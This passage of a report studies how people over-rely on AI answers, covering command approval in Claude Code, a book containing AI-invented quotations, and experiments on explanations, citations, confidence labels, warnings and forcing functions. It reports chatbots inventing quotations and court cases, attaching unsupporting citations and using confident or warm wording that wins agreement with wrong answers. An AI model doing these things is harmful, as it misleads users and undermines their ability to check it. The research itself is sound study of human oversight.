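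If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, the multiplier from the earlier formula is 1.12, even lower than for Shaw and Nave's participants in Study 1. This is only a rough comparison because the two rates come from different groups. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to promote an automatic check that replaces most approval requests.

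Users are much pickier about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code submits for approval. Some of those rejections will reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. Even so, a plan is a more natural place to stop and think than the fiftieth request to run a command, because it is a single document about something the user cares about and it comes before any work has been done.

The rise in interruptions is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that people oversee the program well. Only about a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the program was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. Interrupting doesn't help once the program has deleted something that can't be recovered. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions taken through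 its wider service for developers are irreversible, but approval beforehand matters most for those actions.

### Invented quotations in a book about truth

In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth. It contained more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations, according to the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He called the errors accidental and took full responsibility.

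The quotations went wrong in different ways, and the same quick check wouldn't have caught them all.

| Quotation | What was wrong | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist Kara Swisher, comparing a language model to a mirror | She never said it | Look for the original article or recording, or ask her |
| Two passages credited to Lisa Feldman Barrett's *How Emotions Are Made* | Neither is in the book | Search the book |
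| Meredith Broussard, credited to her book *Artificial Unintelligence* | She said it in a 2023 radio interview | Search the book |
| Lee McIntyre, on falsehood as "ideological supremacy" | Only the first part is accurate | Compare the whole quotation with the source, word for word |

Pasting a few words into a search engine might have made matters worse, because it could have turned up Broussard's real words or the genuine half of McIntyre's sentence, and a hurried author would then have accepted both quotations. Judging quotations by their plausibility fails too. McIntyre, who studies the philosophy of science, said the ideas in the quotations attributed to him were "concordant with my work". Barrett could tell at once that hers were wrong because they describe emotions in a way she rejects, but someone who knows her work less well might not notice.

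Someone could have kept the false quotations out in every case by opening the cited source, looking for the entire quotation, and cutting it if it wasn't there. Asking the chatbot whether its quotations were real would not have been a substitute, as the lawyers who cited invented court cases discovered in 2023.

The book had a foreword by the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and endorsements from several well-known journalists. People who write forewords and endorsements don't normally check quotations, so their involvement wasn't evidence that anyone had checked the quotations in this book.

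### Time, evidence, competence and responsibility

Reviewers need enough time to check. Tracing 200 quotations in a book, at ten minutes each, would take about 33 hours. Axios points out that double-checking can use up the hours an AI tool saved, which gives busy workers a reason to skip it. Skipping it is sometimes sensible, as the break-even calculation showed, but an organisation that advertises human review has presumably decided that errors are worth catching. It can help reviewers by asking them to make fewer decisions. A programmer is more likely to read what they are approving if it is one plan rather than 50 commands.

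Time to check an AI's answer does little good without evidence that could contradict it. The nurses and students did no better when the system added notes to its predictions, perhaps because the notes came from the same system and could mislead them in the same way. Patients' vital signs, a program's test results or the text of a cited book are better evidence because they don't depend on the AI's answer.

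The effect of competence is harder to determine, because people who know a subject aren't necessarily good at catching an AI's mistakes in it. Digital Health Insights reports on experiments with doctors in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how sensitive they were to a treatment. In one experiment, patients recovered equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice that it was useless. They did no better than people without medical training had done in an earlier study. Knowing about AI may help a little more. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people familiar with terms such as "hallucination" checked no more than others, but they got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong. The example of the Greek teachers suggests that confidence with technology doesn't have the same effect.

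Finally, someone has to be responsible for finding the errors. Axios cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to check AI-written content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the mistakes. Consequences can change that, as rewards and feedback did for Shaw and Nave's participants, but only if they reach the reviewer. When an author, an editor and a publisher handle the same manuscript, each can assume that another has checked the quotations. A publisher that wants them checked has to name a person to do it, pay for the 33 hours, and insist on seeing a source for each quotation.

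## How interface design changes reliance

A person who asks a chatbot about a houseplant or a drug dose has no reviewer to check the answer, but the company behind the chatbot decides whether the answer comes with an explanation, a list of sources, a note about confidence, a warning or a delay. Everyone who uses the product sees these features, so even a small improvement could prevent many errors.

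A design helps only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers proportionally more than acceptance of correct ones, which raises h ÷ f in the earlier formula. Suppose that, in the example of a thousand answers, a new layout lowered acceptance of correct answers from 95% to 90% and of wrong answers from 80% to 60%. The user would avoid 20 more false beliefs but miss 45 more true ones, and the share of accepted answers that were true would rise from 91.4% to 93.1%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors would do. If the layout instead cut both rates by a quarter, the user would be more sceptical, but the share would stay at 91.4%.

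Many studies of interface design measure only how much people trust the answers. If average trust rises, people may have become more willing to believe correct answers, wrong answers or both.

### Explanations

Chatbots usually add supporting details to their answers, but these may not help readers spot mistakes. *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study of earlier AI systems in which adding explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

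In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make checking easy. They suggested that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. For example, a line drawn through a maze is a useful explanation of the way out because checking whether the line crosses a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also notes, in a summary of earlier research, that making verification more worthwhile can reduce overreliance.

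Explanations of facts seldom make an answer quicker to check, as a line drawn through a maze does. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a museum's opening and adds two sentences about the museum's history, the reader has more claims to check and no quicker way to check any of them.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and sources in the same experiment. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a response from an AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance using real chatbots. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

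| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than correct ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers looked more plausible. The changes between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

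Explanations raised agreement with Theta's correct answers by 11 points and with its incorrect answers by about 5. The larger rise for correct answers isn't good evidence that people had become more discerning. Their own hunches were mostly wrong on these questions, so they started out agreeing less with the correct answers. Anything that made them defer to Theta more would have narrowed that gap, since someone who deferred every time would have agreed with 100% of both.

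People were also less inclined to ask follow-up questions when they saw an explanation. They said they would ask one for 65% of the wrong answers that had neither an explanation nor sources, compared with 28% of those that had an explanation. Asking the same chatbot a follow-up question isn't a check, but the drop suggests that people felt the matter was settled.

Kim and colleagues suspect that chatbots explain so much because companies train them on people's preferences, and people prefer longer, more detailed answers. If so, the training encourages explanations even though they make wrong answers more convincing.

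Some explanations revealed the error. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta said yes, then gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share about half. When an explanation contradicted the answer like this, 69.7% of people still agreed with the wrong answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The lower agreement fits Vasconcelos's account, because a reader could find the mistake with simple arithmetic and no outside source.

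The evidence on contradictions is limited because only three of Theta's wrong answers contained them, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. None of the correct answers did, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also lead people to reject a correct answer. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), where people also answered questions with Theta's help, inconsistent explanations affected measures such as confidence and time spent but not how many questions people got right.

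### Sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when the AI system Theta gave links to sources without an explanation, participants' agreement with its correct answers rose by 6 points and their agreement with its wrong answers fell by 10. Most of the improvement on wrong answers disappeared when Theta gave an explanation as well.

Most people never opened a link. Of the 308 participants, 189 opened none and 45 opened at least one for all four answers that had them. The difference between opening a source and leaving it closed was large:

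| | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| Had sources but opened none | 74.8% | 75.8% |

People who left the sources closed couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones. Those who opened a source could, but they still agreed with 63% of the wrong answers and took about two minutes per question instead of one. Participants chose whether to look, so some of the difference may reflect what sort of person opens a link. Most of the links led to accurate, relevant pages, which users of real products can't assume.

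*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, tested how relevant and irrelevant citations affect trust in a chatbot's answers. The researchers invited 303 people to ask the chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, and others saw one or five, as numbers in square brackets. Hovering over a number showed a web address. Some participants got addresses relevant to the answer, while others got addresses drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

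In one study, citations raised people's trust in AI answers even when the citations were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The researchers found the relevant citations by searching Google for each finished answer and attaching the top results, so even these weren't the sources of the answers. A reader who sees a number after a sentence will naturally assume that the sentence came from that source.

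People hovered over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, and they trusted those answers less. They may have looked because they were already doubtful, as Ding and colleagues had predicted, so this doesn't show that looking at the citations lowered their trust. Hovering was also a very weak check, since it showed only the page's address. Still, once people had looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without any citation.

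Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found much the same with 4,927 American adults, who rated AI search results on subjects such as inflation, gun control and how often adults need vaccines. People trusted results more and were more willing to share them when they included references, and valid references had no more effect than broken or made-up ones. Ding's participants may have been warier of bad citations because a web address about an unrelated subject looks wrong at a glance, whereas a made-up reference on the right subject doesn't.

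Other decorations had similar effects. Li and Aral added a line stating what share of users had found the result helpful, using randomly generated percentages. People trusted results with high percentages more than those with low ones.

Both studies measured trust rather than whether people accepted right and wrong answers, so they don't give values for h and f. But if citations raise trust regardless of their quality, they can't help people tell good answers from bad ones.

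### How a citation replaces a check

A footnote in a book is some evidence that a claim is true even if the reader never looks it up. The author had to find the source and had reason to be careful, because other readers might look it up and expose a mistake. An AI system can attach a link with almost no effort, and users who find that it doesn't support the answer seldom tell anyone. The link looks like a footnote, but a mistake in it is much less likely to be exposed.

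Ding and colleagues borrow the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't stand over the car while the mechanic works. This suggests that citations can discourage the checking they are meant to encourage, because being able to check an answer makes it seem more trustworthy, and people are less likely to check an answer they trust.

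In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a source for about 26% of the answers that had one. The Pew Research Center found a 1% click rate for AI Overviews, which suggests that people open cited sources even less often outside the laboratory. Participants in the experiment were paid to answer hard questions and had nowhere else to look, so the sources probably helped them about as much as ordinary links can.

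Companies could make the evidence easier to reach. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, cite research in which people engaged more with sources when the evidence was part of the page, for example behind a dropdown button. If the Bob Marley overview had shown the relevant sentence from each page it linked to, a reader could have seen in seconds that one page didn't mention the date and another gave two different years. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, so that people see the sources before they are satisfied with the explanation. Neither change would help if the source repeated the error.

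### Expressed confidence

A language model often has some information about whether its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. When the model chooses among four options, for example, it assigns each a probability, and researchers can treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches the reader. In experiments with 301 people, they showed participants answers from three models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then paired correct answers with wrong ones and counted how often the correct one had received the higher rating, a measure on which guessing would score 50%.

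| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers of its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 59% |

The models' confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the models' explanations did little better than guessing at which answers were right. Readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Readers who expected the usual accuracy would have been overconfident for that reason alone, but the choice of questions doesn't explain why they had such trouble telling which answers were right.

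In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. A company could therefore shorten its chatbot's explanations without making users any worse at judging the answers.

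The model's wording also affected people's confidence, which was lowest when the model wrote that it was not sure and highest when it wrote that it was sure. The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to the model's real confidence, so they analysed only the cases in which the two happened to match. In those cases, readers were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This analysis only simulates a chatbot that reports its real confidence. People who used such a chatbot for weeks might learn to take its statements of uncertainty more seriously, or to ignore them.

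Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgments, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know the right one, so the information would be more useful to a person who could look the answer up.

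### When the label is wrong

Stated confidence can help readers only if it is accurate, because they tend to believe it either way. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong. One advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. Some answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage.

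On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 and those marked low confidence 3.62. They rated correct answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and it raised ratings of wrong answers as much as those of correct ones. These differences are small, and several of the designs did no better than having no indicator.

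People also disagreed about what confidence meant. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, who variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." For this person, the label took the place of a check, as a citation can. Another used the label more sensibly, to decide how much research to do.

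Li and Aral coloured parts of the text to show how certain the AI was. This lowered trust even when some of the colouring showed high certainty, perhaps because it reminded people that the AI could be wrong. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Friendliness can increase reliance, as when a warm chatbot made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers.

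Expressed doubt might be better used to prompt checking. In a 2025 workshop paper, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park combined the phrase "I'm not sure" with citations that either supported the answer or were unrelated to it. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot expressed doubt and 30% when it didn't, so the phrase worked as what Levine calls a trigger. Those who opened an unrelated source usually rejected the answer.

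In a study by Sohn and colleagues, expressing doubt lowered acceptance of answers from 63.3% to 56.7% when the citations were relevant, and from 60% to 50% when they were unrelated. Each condition had 60 answers, so the drops amount to four and six answers. Only six people took part, so the results justify a larger study and little more. The results were also broken down by whether the citation matched, not by whether the answer was correct, so we still don't know whether expressing doubt helps people reject wrong answers.

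### Warnings

Warnings are easy to add to an interface. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments with an imaginary disease. Participants judged whether a patient was ill by deciding whether an image showed more dark or light cells. An AI labelled each of the 60 images. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which all had the same 60:40 mixture of colours.

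In the first experiment, the warning gave the AI's error rate. Students who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made errors on 13% of the images it mislabelled, compared with 29% for students who read nothing about its accuracy.

The second experiment, with 198 people, tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. People who read it made errors on about 17% of the images the AI had mislabelled, compared with 30% for those who didn't. On equally difficult images that the AI had labelled correctly, both groups made errors about 6% of the time. People who read the warning therefore rejected more of the AI's wrong labels without rejecting more of its correct ones.

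The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who had no AI. The last column shows errors made after the researchers switched the AI off, on images with the mixture it had mislabelled.

| Group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on similar images where the AI was right | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| AI without a warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
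| No AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

This time the warning made no reliable difference while people were using the AI. Both groups with AI made about eight times as many errors as people working alone on the images that the AI mislabelled. The AI helped with the similar images that it labelled correctly, but not enough to make up for the extra errors. Over all 60 images, people with AI made about four errors each, with or without the warning, and people without AI made about two.

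Vicente and Matute emphasise the results from after they switched the AI off, when people who had read no warning still made its characteristic mistake more often than people who had never used it. The difference between people who had read the warning and those who had never used the AI wasn't statistically reliable. But neither was the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, so the evidence that a warning stops people from learning an AI's errors is weaker than it first appears.

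Warnings are also easier to act on with cell images, because anyone who doubted the AI could look at the picture and see which colour was more common. People working alone rarely got the relevant images wrong. Readers can't check a date in a chatbot's answer just by looking at it. Jones and colleagues' students had read that their assistant might be wrong, and it still persuaded many of them. A chatbot warning probably needs to come with an easy way to check the answer.

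### Making people stop and think

If people accept AI answers too quickly, a designer can add steps that slow them down. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, and doctors and pilots have long used them in the form of checklists.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard published a test with about 200 online workers. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, while others had to wait for the AI's answer to appear. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's answer wrong, people who faced these obstacles did better than people who only received explanations, according to Communications of the ACM. But they disliked the obstacles. The obstacles most helped people who tended to enjoy thinking hard, and who may have needed the help least.

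Answering before seeing the AI's answer may help with a puzzle or a diagnosis, but people learn nothing from guessing the museum's opening year. They may also keep a wrong first answer. In the game-show experiment, participants guessed first and mostly kept their guesses, even when they knew the AI was better than they were.

A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 answers adds up to 8 hours and 20 minutes, enough time for 250 two-minute checks. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and a check catches 80% of errors, checking 250 answers at random would find about 20 errors. A user who accepts 80% of wrong answers would otherwise have accepted about 16 of those. To do as much good as the checks, the delay would have to reduce the share of wrong answers the user accepts from 80% to 64%. It would have to reduce that share further if the user chose which answers to check with some care.

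Newer experiments ask people to think about something specific. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that write a plan before drafting a document. They gave 214 people five writing tasks and planted errors in the AI's work for three of the tasks. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

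The group that considered the plan's assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts and didn't report a heavier mental load than the others. But it differed reliably only from the group that considered alternative steps, which accepted the most. Neither group differed reliably from the people who got no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result reversed, and the odds of judging the work correctly were less than half as high with the assumptions questions as with no questions. The experiment therefore gives little reason to add either kind of question.

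Users preferred the questions about alternative steps, even though those questions had the worst results. This finding and the complaints in Buçinca's experiment suggest that user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design prevents errors.

There may still be good ways to prompt thought. According to *Is That Clear?*, questions written to make people reason about an AI's answer can help them recognise flawed claims. Buçinca's group has also built a system that estimates how much each user relies on the AI and intervenes more with heavy users of its answers. That would spare careful users some of the annoyance. It might also keep people from giving up on the product. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist, told *Communications of the ACM* that people usually give up on consumer software when it demands effort.

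The table compares the designs. An arrow shows a change in how often people agreed with the AI, unless the entry lists a different measure.

| Design | Effect on wrong answers | Effect on correct answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% | Longer to read; fewer follow-up questions |
| Relevant sources, no explanation (Kim and colleagues) | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | About a minute more per question for those who open one |
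| Random or invalid citations (Ding and colleagues; Li and Aral) | Trust rose overall; not measured separately | Trust rose overall; not measured separately | Unearned trust |
| Longer explanation (Steyvers and colleagues) | More confidence | More confidence | Longer to read |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues) | Readers could better tell them from correct answers; their own answers didn't improve | Readers could better tell them from wrong answers | Requires a model that knows when it is unsure |
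| High-confidence instead of low-confidence label (Warren and colleagues) | Seemed slightly more accurate | Seemed slightly more accurate | Misleads when the label is wrong |
| "I'm not sure" with a citation (Sohn and colleagues) | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | More time spent opening sources |
| General warning (Vicente and Matute) | 30% → 17% in one experiment; 35% → 32%, not reliable, in another | Little change | A few seconds |
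| Answering first or waiting (Buçinca's experiment) | Better decisions than with explanations alone | Unclear; a wrong first answer may stick | Time and annoyance |
| Questions about the AI's plan (Ghosh and colleagues) | No reliable improvement over no questions | No reliable change | Time to answer them; no reliable rise in mental load |
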